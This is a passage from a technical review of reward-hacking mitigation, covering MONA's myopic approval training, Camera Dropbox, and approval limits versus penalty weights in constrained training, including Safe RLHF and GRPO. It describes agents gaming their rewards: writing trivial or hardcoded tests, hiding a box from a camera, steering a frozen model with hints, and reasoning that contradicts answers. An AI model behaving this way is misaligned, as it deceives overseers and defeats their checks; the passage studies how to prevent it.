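Under MONA, the early change to the test setup competes with the other edits the agent could make at that point. If an ordinary edit would also score 0.96, the two tie whatever happens later, and the agent's choice depends on the habits it had before this training. MONA removes the pressure towards the hack that every rule in the table creates, but it doesn't push the agent away from the hack.

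### The coding experiment

In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model's tests created a real tie of this sort. The model wrote the tests first and then a program to pass them. MONA and ordinary training used identical rewards and differed only in whether training credited the test-writing step with the program's later score.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash and described it in the prompt as a bad programmer, because without that description it was too good at these problems to show much improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times.

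After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty text. The MONA agent also tested it on whole sentences, single letters and a single space.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Returning the input takes eight fewer characters than calling Python's sorting function, which reduces the penalty for long code by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same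 answer.

The ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on the held-out tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, so lack of exposure doesn't explain why the MONA agent avoided it.

The rating did not account for coverage, so no approval limit would exclude ten copies of one correct test. Under strict priority, those copies would tie with ten thorough tests on approval, and the program's score would decide between them. Easy tests may even get slightly higher approval because they are easier to get right; the MONA agent's more ambitious tests included some wrong answers. MONA agents didn't resort to trivial tests in these runs, but a stronger optimiser might exploit the higher approval for easy tests within the single step.

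MONA does not protect against hacks of that kind. Farquhar and colleagues report that their agent sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that identified each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code outweighed the gain from this trick, so the reward, not the short horizon, discouraged it.

A further experiment, in which a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training.

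### Lengthening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4×4 grid, to study horizons longer than one step but shorter than the whole task, which two-step tasks can't show. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in unseen, and then push in the first as well.

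Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A game lasts at most 50 moves, so moves subtract at most 0.50 in total, and an agent that counts reward over the whole game always gains by pushing in the second box. The researchers calculated approval as how good each situation would be for an agent that pushes in one box and stops. They sometimes added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

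They then varied the optimization horizon $M$. Counting so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k\, r^I(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \; + \; r^A(s_{t+M-1},a_{t+M-1}).$$

An action gets credit for the rewards over $M$ steps and for the overseer's approval at the end of them. This sum excludes later rewards completely instead of discounting them. They can still have an indirect effect when $M$ is above 1, because rewards just beyond the $M$-step window shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards inside the window.

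With exact approval and a horizon of one, the agent learned the intended behaviour. Longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons remained safe. Developers usually won't know how many steps a hack takes, so they can't use this result to choose a horizon.

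A shorter horizon is also not always safer or weaker. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent with a horizon of one earns 91 in total and an agent with a horizon of two earns −91. The one-step agent does better only because the action that looks best at first happens to lead somewhere good. An agent can also set up a hack by accident and then need only a few steps to exploit it. The researchers think these accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for such setups.

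In another experiment, training started from a neural network policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. This suggests that MONA can remove an existing habit, at least in a game this small and with exact approval.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data for the neural-network version. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original training runs, so they confirm the published difference but don't replicate the experiment.

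Exact approval is unrealistic, so Heath also tried a learned approver. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The approver also learned from examples of hacks, whereas MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't recognise hacks.

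### Approval that depends on outcomes

The theorem about control incentives requires approval to be a prediction. If the overseer waits to see how a task turns out and then scores its early steps, later states affect the approval. The horizon is still formally one step, but the early steps can again be rewarded for the outcome through the overseer's scores.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a subtler version. After the agent's first step, a separate frozen model finished the task, and its result became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it soon learned to leave hints in its first step that steered the frozen model towards the high-scoring answer. A coding agent could similarly write trivial tests that make the program easier for the frozen model to write.

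MONA rules out the popular shortcut of scoring each step automatically by how often attempts succeed after it, because those scores contain the same outcome information that MONA is designed to keep out. Farquhar and colleagues would still let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opened, to avoid careless mistakes.

In their view, approval is safest when it depends on whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't carry out. They expect that the overseer should usually instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what it does next. Handing the prediction to a more capable forecaster allows more ambitious plans but adds a risk. For example, traders in a prediction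 market might notice that a hack will succeed and bet on a high score without telling the overseer why.

### What MONA gives up

An agent that learns only what an overseer can foresee will miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In Go, the outcome reward is exactly right, so a myopic agent would play worse with no benefit in return. Myopic training makes more sense where the outcome reward may be wrong, because a surprising plan could just as easily be a reward hack as a good strategy.

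For this reason, they didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They judged that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them.

Hacking has since become a more practical concern. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent leading models hack their rewards, in some cases causing real-world incidents. It also warns that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. This weakens the argument for waiting, though MONA would help only with hacks that take several steps.

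Hu and colleagues propose a different remedy that doesn't shorten the horizon. When a monitor detects a hack, training stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the developer later removes. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks the monitors couldn't detect. If the method works at a larger scale, a developer could prevent some undetected hacks without giving up long-horizon outcome reward.

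Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues note his point that a model trained this way might still learn to plan internally. To score well with an overseer who rewards useful long-term plans, the model has to work out which plans are useful, and that takes long-term reasoning whatever the training horizon.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the horizon itself matters. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval that an overseer gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. An agent that maximises long-run reward will have the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on $M$ if its reward is

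$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

So any behaviour that myopic training favours, long-horizon training could favour too, with a suitable reward.

But a developer wouldn't normally use that reward. Suppose approval scores normally go no higher than 1, but the overseer mistakenly gives a 10 for deleting logs in one unusual state. A myopic agent will delete the logs if it is already in that state, but it gets no reward for reaching it. An agent trained on the plain sum of approval scores over a task will seek the state out. The converted reward prevents this by subtracting those 10 points when the agent enters the state. The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't show that a short horizon is useless for the scores developers have.

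A harder problem is that the overseer has to predict outcomes, whereas ordinary training uses the actual ones. An overseer who approves the first steps of a long plan must think through much of the rest, and that gets more difficult as agents become more capable than their overseers. The agent won't learn the plan if the predictions are too vague, but predictions detailed enough to teach it may include whatever in the plan would mislead the overseer.

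### Combining approval limits with short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues point out that giving approval for each step and crediting earlier steps for later rewards are separate choices. A developer can therefore set one horizon for outcome reward and another for approval. Single-step hacks remain possible in every combination, but the combinations differ in which multi-step hacks training encourages.

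| Outcome reward counts over | Approval counts over | Multi-step hacks that can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Whole task | Those that raise the final score, and those that win undeserved approval later |
| Whole task | One step | Those that raise the final score |
| A few steps | One step | Those that pay off within those few steps |
| One step | Whole task | Those that win undeserved approval later |
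| One step | One step | None |

MONA, in the last row, still contains a weighted sum because it adds immediate reward to approval within each step. Suppose the agent reaches its last step with one test failing. Deleting the test earns an immediate reward of 1 and an approval of 0.30, for a total of 1.30. An honest edit with a 30% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.30 and an approval of 0.95, for a total of 1.25. MONA selects the deletion despite the overseer's low approval. Requiring an approval of at least 0.50 at each step would exclude it.

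An approval limit stops a step the overseer dislikes from being chosen for its immediate reward, while a short horizon stops a distant reward from reinforcing steps the overseer has no reason to dislike.

One way to combine an approval constraint with a short reward horizon is to require approval of at least 0.80 on every step and count outcome reward over five steps. Suppose the patient policy changes the test setup at step 3, exploits the change at step 38 and passes the tests at step 40. Step 38 gets credit for the success, but step 3 doesn't. Training can then teach the agent to exploit a weak test setup it comes across, but not to create one thirty-five steps in advance. If the agent could do both in the last five steps, the hack would get full credit and meet the approval minimum.

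Honest work loses credit in the same way. If the agent finds the real fault at step 3, only the overseer's approval can reinforce the discovery.

Strict priority can be combined with a short horizon in a similar way. The agent would filter its actions by approval, then choose among the rest by the outcome reward of the next few steps. In the coding experiment, even a horizon of two would bring the hack back, since trivial tests can tie with thorough ones on approval and the program is scored at the second step.

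The example also shows that a horizon given in steps is hard to interpret without knowing the step size. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable harm in a single step. For a computer-using agent, they suggest that a step might contain around a hundred clicks, so a horizon of five steps would cover about five hundred clicks.

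A Lagrangian method could enforce the approval limit by scoring each step on its short-horizon outcome reward plus the multiplier times its approval. The zero-gap theorem would no longer guarantee the result, because it assumes that the policy maximises a single total over the whole task, and training on short windows doesn't do that.

The developer also has to choose the horizon, and the measured reward is a poor guide. In Camera Dropbox, the shortest horizons were too short to solve the task, intermediate ones produced the intended behaviour, and longer ones allowed the hack. The hack earned the most reward. As with a weight, a developer would have to compare several settings using a trusted evaluation not used in training.

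## Is a limit easier to set than a weight?

A developer usually has to find a good weight or horizon by training with several values and comparing the results. An approval limit would be easier to set if the developer could state it in advance and meet it in a single run. That depends on whether the developer can interpret the limit, whether training reaches it, and whether anyone knows the right level. Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside language models. These mainly test whether training reaches a given level, which is often chosen for convenience.

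### Seven runs or one

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They put a fixed weight on the share of connections in use and searched for a weight that would bring it within one percentage point of 50%. This took seven training runs:

| Run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
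| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A limit of 50% directly specifies a half-empty network, whereas a reader could not guess that result from a weight of 0.221. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a constrained method can reach the same target in one run.

All seven runs were needed only to land close to the limit. A developer who just had to stay below 50% could have stopped after the second run, which used 25.3% of the connections and still classified 99.97% of the training examples correctly. The last run scored 99.99%. The extra runs are worth doing only if going well below the limit has a drawback.

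In another experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a Lagrangian multiplier. None of the weights came within a point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with 84% accuracy, while the weight of 2.15 overshot it by five points, which lowered accuracy to 74%.

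The step size has a wide usable range because it controls how fast the multiplier moves, while the limit controls where it stops. The classifier starts about 20 points short of the target, so with a step size of 0.0001, 10,000 updates raise the multiplier to only about 0.0001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 0.2. In all the successful runs, the multiplier settled near 1.83. With a larger step size, it reaches that value sooner and then stops rising because the classifier has met the target. Of the five step sizes that failed, one was zero and the other four were too small for the multiplier to reach that value in time.

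Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The final multiplier of 1.83 is an obvious candidate. So the experiment shows that the usable range of weights is narrow, but it doesn't rule out a weight that works.

The multiplier adds little computation. The median run took 5.68 seconds instead of 5.40 in the classification task, an overhead of 5.2%, and 8.30 minutes instead of 8.17 with a limit on connections, an overhead of 1.6%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the exact percentages don't mean much. At 8.17 minutes each, seven runs with fixed weights would take about 57 minutes. Both methods need the overseer's score for every step, so approval would add the same amount of work to each run.

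Both problems suit a multiplier unusually well because the computer can calculate the constrained quantity exactly at each update, whereas it has to estimate an agent's average approval from a batch of attempts.

### Several requirements at once

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with agents that learn to navigate a video game. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination.

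With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of those agents also navigated well. With both the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 combinations of weights produced a good agent that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced a good agent that met them all.

If the overseer gives one approval score per step, the developer has only one weight to choose, so this explosion doesn't arise. It would arise if the overseer scored permission, correctness and readability separately and the developer wanted a minimum for each.

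When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits through multipliers, the agent satisfied all of them but failed at the navigation task. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not improve without temporarily breaking a limit. They solved this by adding another limit, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and using that limit's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. The final agent satisfied every limit and navigated successfully. However, it trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each agent in the weight search, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

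### Whether training reaches the limit

Spoor and colleagues ran a broader test on eight robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They set two cost limits for each task. A cost limit is a maximum, unlike an approval limit, which is a minimum. They compared the plain multiplier update and the damped PID update with the best of 25 fixed multipliers, averaging over ten runs.

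In the PointGoal task, a robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding hazards:

| Method | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Plain update | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| PID update | 22.34 | 27.47 | 24.73 | 30.84 |

At a limit of 10, the PID update earned more than three times the return of the plain update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Its result is close to what the plain update achieved with a limit of 25, so the PID agent was in effect working under a looser limit than the one the researchers had set.

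The settings may explain this result. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, which multiplied the running total of violations by 0.0001, while the plain update used a step size of 0.035. The PID multiplier may have risen too slowly. If so, the agent ended up far from the requested level because of a poor setting, even though the limit was clear.

The eight tasks and two limits make 16 combinations. The plain update kept average cost within the limit in 12 of them, the PID update in nine and the best fixed multiplier in nine. When the plain update missed, its cost was at most 11% over the limit. The fixed multipliers were much less precise, even though each was the best from a sweep. One gave an average cost of 4.75 under a limit of 25, and another gave 506 under a limit of 400. The plain update was therefore better at reaching a requested level than a careful search over weights.

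The PID update sometimes did best, though. In a running task with a limit of 25, it met the limit and earned the highest return of the three.

Cost also varies between runs. In PointGoal, the plain update's average cost is 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, about a third of them would exceed the limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need. A stricter limit would help, but the developer would then have to choose a safety margin too.

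In other experiments, multipliers were harder to tune than Ramirez and colleagues found. *CSPO* (2026) varied the multiplier's starting value in a standard Lagrangian method. A high value often left the agent too cautious, and a low one could lead to long periods of violation. The multiplier's update speed also affected how much the cost oscillated. The paper proposes a competing algorithm, which gave the researchers a reason to look for these weaknesses, but the results fit what happened in PointGoal.

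Zhang and colleagues developed a method that starts with a loose limit and gradually tightens it. They found that plain and PID updates exceeded the limit 45% to 81% of the time during training on two tasks. Their method still needed some tuning, though less. Changing one of its settings from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on a driving task from 20% to 70%, which was still below the 79% for PID.

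A limit can also be too strict for the available training time. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands learned to play the piano under one of four limits on the power they used. After 5 million training steps, two constrained algorithms still used more power than the strictest limit allowed. A developer in this position can't easily tell whether the limit is impossible to meet or just needs more training. Loosening the limit didn't reliably improve accuracy. One of the algorithms played least accurately under the loosest limit, though with three runs per setting this could be chance.

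### Where small errors are expensive

Even when training meets a limit exactly, a slightly wrong limit can do a lot of harm. How much depends on the slope of the trade-off curve, which is the extra return the agent could earn for each unit by which the limit is loosened. Tightening the limit a little removes a lot of return where the curve is steep and almost none where it is flat.

Spoor and colleagues used two limits in PointGoal. With the plain update, relaxing the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return. In another task, a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed restriction. Relaxing the cost limit from 25 to 400 left the return at about 1,683, although the cost rose from 25 to 358. Spoor and colleagues found that the return curve for this task is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. Lowering the limit from 25 to 20 could therefore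 reduce the return a lot, while lowering it from 200 to 150 would hardly change it.

The hypothetical coding agent has the same problem near the top of the approval scale. If it can choose between policies at random for each task, raising the limit on average approval from 0.94 to 0.95 lowers outcome reward by 0.009. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers outcome reward by 0.40, because only the timid policy meets the new limit.

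The choice of policy is most sensitive to the weight on straight stretches of the curve, such as the one between the hack and the careful policy. At a sharp corner, a weight is easier to set than a limit, because a wide range of weights leads to the same policy. For example, the careful coding policy sits at a corner where any weight between 0.909 and 40 selects it, but if the agent can mix policies, a limit must be exactly 0.95 to select it alone. A developer who expects a corner like this has a good reason to prefer a weight.

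The shape of the curve is hard to know in advance. Spoor and colleagues drew their curves by training with all 25 weights. A developer could estimate the shape roughly from three or four limits, but would still have to train and compare several agents.

### What level to ask for

Ramirez and colleagues picked 50% and 70% for demonstrations, and Safety Gymnasium's usual cost limit of 25 is similarly arbitrary. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a limit like this confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. If a cost represents a collision with a person, no collision is acceptable, so the only meaningful limit is zero. They accept positive limits for things like battery use, where the robot has a real budget.

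Their algorithm also has a setting, the share of the greatest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. They prove that, for any share strictly between zero and one, an idealised version solves problems with finitely many states. If zero cost is possible, it reaches zero cost and the highest return available at that cost. Like a step size, the setting affects how training reaches the answer but doesn't change which answer is right.

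For a coding agent, a limit of zero makes sense for clearly defined events, such as deleting a test without permission. It makes less sense for approval in general, since even a good agent will sometimes take a clumsy step. The developer then has to choose a limit above zero, and approval scores have no units that would suggest one.

A limit on approval is especially hard to set when the overseer is a model trained on comparisons. Such a model usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that the developer could add any amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt without changing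 any predicted preference. But that could change whether the average score meets a fixed limit. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a reward threshold of −12 in one setup and −0.5 in another both corresponded to answers that won or tied half of their comparisons.

#### Measuring from a reference policy

A developer can set a limit without a zero point by measuring approval relative to an agent they already know. For example, they might require the new agent's approval to be at least as high as the previous release's, on the same tasks and with the same overseer. Latham and Moharrami show that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect this kind of limit, because the constant cancels out. The limit also adapts if the developer switches to an overseer who marks everything 0.1 lower.

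Latham and Moharrami set the limit in their own experiment differently. They wanted the safest answers that were still helpful enough, so they required helpfulness to rise 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest average available. This put the limit at −0.647, compared with the reference policy's −0.887. The 70% is easier to interpret than −0.647 and carries over to other scales, but they still had to choose it, and they say it isn't an externally calibrated minimum.

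This approach resembles slack in strict priority, but it measures up from a reference rather than down from the best attainable approval. The advantage is that the developer can examine the reference agent's work and decide whether it is good enough.

Still, an agent can match the reference policy's approval without matching its behavior. If the reference is the plain coding policy, the mixture of careful work and hacking has the same average approval. Requiring 70% of the possible improvement over the plain policy would raise the limit to 0.912 and cut the share of hacked tasks from 27% to about 7%. The developer can get a sensible limit from the reference policy, but must also decide what to average approval over.

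#### Counting acceptable steps

Roy and colleagues avoid arbitrary units by counting events. Each step scores 1 when a certain behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the average is the share of steps with that behaviour. A developer can then require the behaviour in 99% of steps and know what that means without a trial run. They note that researchers on an earlier project first had to train an agent without limits to find typical values for the quantities to be limited.

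For approval, the overseer would judge each step acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer would set the minimum share of acceptable steps. People can agree on whether a step is acceptable more consistently than on the difference between scores of 0.79 and 0.81, and the developer can check their agreement on a sample. The overseer still needs a cut-off for what counts as acceptable, but the developer can describe it in words and illustrate it with examples.

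However, limiting the share of unacceptable steps can allow a larger share of hacked tasks. Suppose honest work takes 40 steps, all acceptable, and a hack takes 10, all unacceptable. If 99% of all steps must be acceptable, the agent can hack 3.9% of its tasks, because each hacked task has fewer steps. Counting tasks with any unacceptable step instead would prevent this, though it would also penalise a long task for one clumsy command.

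The overseer can also judge whole attempts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), people compare pairs of attempts and also label each one safe or unsafe. The labels supply the missing zero point, because a model learns to give safe attempts costs of zero or less and unsafe ones costs above zero. The agent must then keep its average cost at or below zero.

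Li and colleagues warn that sorting attempts correctly doesn't guarantee a correct average. Suppose nine attempts have a true cost of −5 each and one disastrous attempt has a cost of 100. The average is 5.5, which breaks the limit. A model that gives the disaster a cost of only 10 still ranks and labels every attempt correctly, but its average is −3.5, so the limit appears to hold. Their remedy is to train the model to place unsafe attempts well above zero. A developer could also avoid the problem by limiting the share of unsafe attempts directly, but then a disaster counts the same as any other failure.

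#### Checking against a trusted measure

None of these methods shows that the chosen level leads to good work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a more direct approach from earlier work on constrained training. The developer trains several agents to maximise a learned score, tracks their quality with a more trusted evaluator, and sets the limit at the score beyond which quality stops improving. The lowest such score across the runs is the safest choice.

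This sets a ceiling on the score to avoid pursuing it too far. The same kind of chart could help choose a minimum for approval. The developer would train agents with several different minimums, have experts examine a sample of their work, and pick the minimum that gave the best results. That would tie the minimum to something the developer cares about, but it takes several training runs and a trusted measure of quality, just like a search for a good weight.

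## Results from training language models

Most of the experiments on setting limits involved simulated robots, whose collisions or power use a computer can measure exactly. With language models, the text needs a judge, which may be a reward model trained on people's preferences, another language model that follows written criteria, or a short program that checks a property such as length. The judge usually scores the complete answer instead of each step, so these experiments test constrained training directly but give only indirect evidence about step approval.

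### Safe RLHF and the pull of the starting model

The approach goes back to Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's choices between answers. Safe RLHF trains a reward model to score complete answers for helpfulness and a separate cost model to score them for harm, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). Its successors HC-RLHF and SafeDPO also judge complete answers, but HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

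RLHF also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, and this penalty softens the jump that a small change in weight can cause. If $S(y)$ is the weighted total for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent initially uses the careful policy on half its tasks and the hack on the other half. With $\beta = 0.001$, training leads it to hack 99.3% of tasks at an approval weight of 0.90 and 0.2% at 0.92. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 51% and 49%. The stronger penalty removes the jump but also keeps the agent closer to its initial behavior, so cutting the hack to 1% of tasks would take an approval weight of about 1.74.

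Chittepu and colleagues use this formula to find a multiplier without training the language model. They generate several answers to each of a small set of prompts, score them for helpfulness and harm, and calculate the average harm score that different multipliers would produce. Raising the multiplier never raises this average, so a simple search finds the value that meets the limit. The developer can then generate several answers to each new prompt and keep the one with the best combined score.

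During training, the policy and the multiplier can keep oscillating, as they did in the coding example. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proposes a method for Safe RLHF that predicts the next change in both the policy and the multiplier and corrects their updates accordingly. The paper proves that the final policy comes close to the best one, with an error that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

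### How GRPO rescales the two signals

More recent experiments often use GRPO, which subtracts the average score for a prompt from each answer's score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. A developer with two signals can add them and then normalise the sum, or normalise each one separately and then add them, and the choice has a large effect.

Suppose four answers receive the following scores, and the weight on approval is 1:

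| Answer | Outcome reward | Approval | Credit if added first | Credit if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.09 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.09 | −2 |

The standard deviation here is 0.50 for outcome reward and 0.05 for approval. If the developer adds the two before normalising, outcome reward contributes about 1.00 to the size of each credit and approval contributes 0.10. If the developer normalises each one before adding them, each contributes 1.

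Suppose all four answers to another prompt pass the tests, with the same approval scores as before. Adding first then gives credits of +1 and −1 based on approval alone, so approval has ten times as much influence as on the first prompt. The weight makes no difference here, even at 0.01 or 100, because it multiplies both the differences in score and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by.

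This is a problem for a Lagrangian method, which relies on the multiplier to enforce the limit. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 has no effect on the second prompt. On the first, it raises approval's contribution from 0.10 to 0.71 and cuts outcome reward's from 1.00 to 0.71.

Normalising first fixes the relative influence of the two signals wherever both vary, but it discards the size of the differences. If the approval scores were 0.801 and 0.800 instead of 0.90 and 0.80, the credits would be the same, even though a gap of 0.001 might be noise. A weight of 1 also no longer means that one point of approval is worth one point of outcome reward.

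Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address a different loss of information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers, one of which fails both. If the rewards are added before they are normalised, the better answer gets a credit of +0.71 whether it passes one check or both. Normalising each reward separately before adding gives it +0.71 for one and +1.41 for both. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises separately and then rescales the credits across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

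They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, separate normalisation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead just left out the division by the standard deviation, none of the outputs had the right format. This may be because the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1. Both rewards scored the finished output.

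### Limits with GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines separate normalisation with Lagrangian multipliers. It uses indicator costs of 0 or 1, as Roy and colleagues do, so each limit is the maximum share of attempts that may break a rule.

The researchers first compared the two orders of normalisation in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Each kind of violation was limited to 1%. When they added the signals first, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, the agent used the violations it was allowed and learned more reliably across five runs.

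A sweep of fixed weights showed the same pattern. With addition first, a weight of just 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated visits to it. The arithmetic would produce this result if, in many groups, every attempt reached the goal or every attempt missed it, since lava would then be the main difference between attempts in the same group.

#### Driving

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model that plans four seconds of driving from camera images. The constraints required it to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. It maximised a mixture of progress, comfort and similar measures subject to these constraints. The overall test score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a hard rule. Both weighted versions in the table normalise the signals before weighting them.

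| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Weights based on the starting model's faults | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constraints, added first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constraints, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

The constraints clearly helped, but the weighted baselines were weak. Both drove worse than the model they started from, so a developer would have rejected them and tried other weights. Two weightings are too few to show that no fixed weights would work. The best constrained model also missed its limit on these test scenes, staying in the drivable area 92.8% of the time instead of the required 99%.

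A Lagrangian version of an older algorithm, PPO, scored 0.737 on real scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing attempts in groups, as GRPO does. The Lagrangian version's scores suggest that much of the improvement came from using constraints at all, although the order of normalisation also mattered within GRPO. The rules applied to whole planned trajectories, so this experiment did not test step approval either.

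#### Arithmetic

In another experiment on school arithmetic, Girgis and colleagues reversed the usual roles by making brevity the objective and correctness a constraint. They required 75% correct answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% from one with 3 billion and 95% from one with 7 billion, because a single high minimum could have been impossible for the smaller models to meet. A developer would therefore need a good idea of what each model could achieve before setting its minimum.

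The models met these limits on the training problems but got only 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% right on the test. They still did better than models trained with Liu and colleagues' weighted method, which got 62.9%, 77.0% and 76.8%.

For the largest model, the weighted version's answers averaged 127 tokens (pieces of words), against 257 for the constrained version. The weighted version may have made a different trade between length and correctness, and another weight might have closed the gap. The smallest models are a better comparison because both methods gave answers of almost the same length. There, the constrained method got 8.3 percentage points more of its answers right. But each comparison used only one setting of the weighted method, so even this result doesn't show that a constraint was needed to do better.

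### Constraints on the quality of reasoning

The closest of these experiments to the coding example is in *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to reason in words before answering questions about images. With a reward for correct answers and proper formatting, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 training steps, but the share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model argued that the right object was a lamp and then answered "box".

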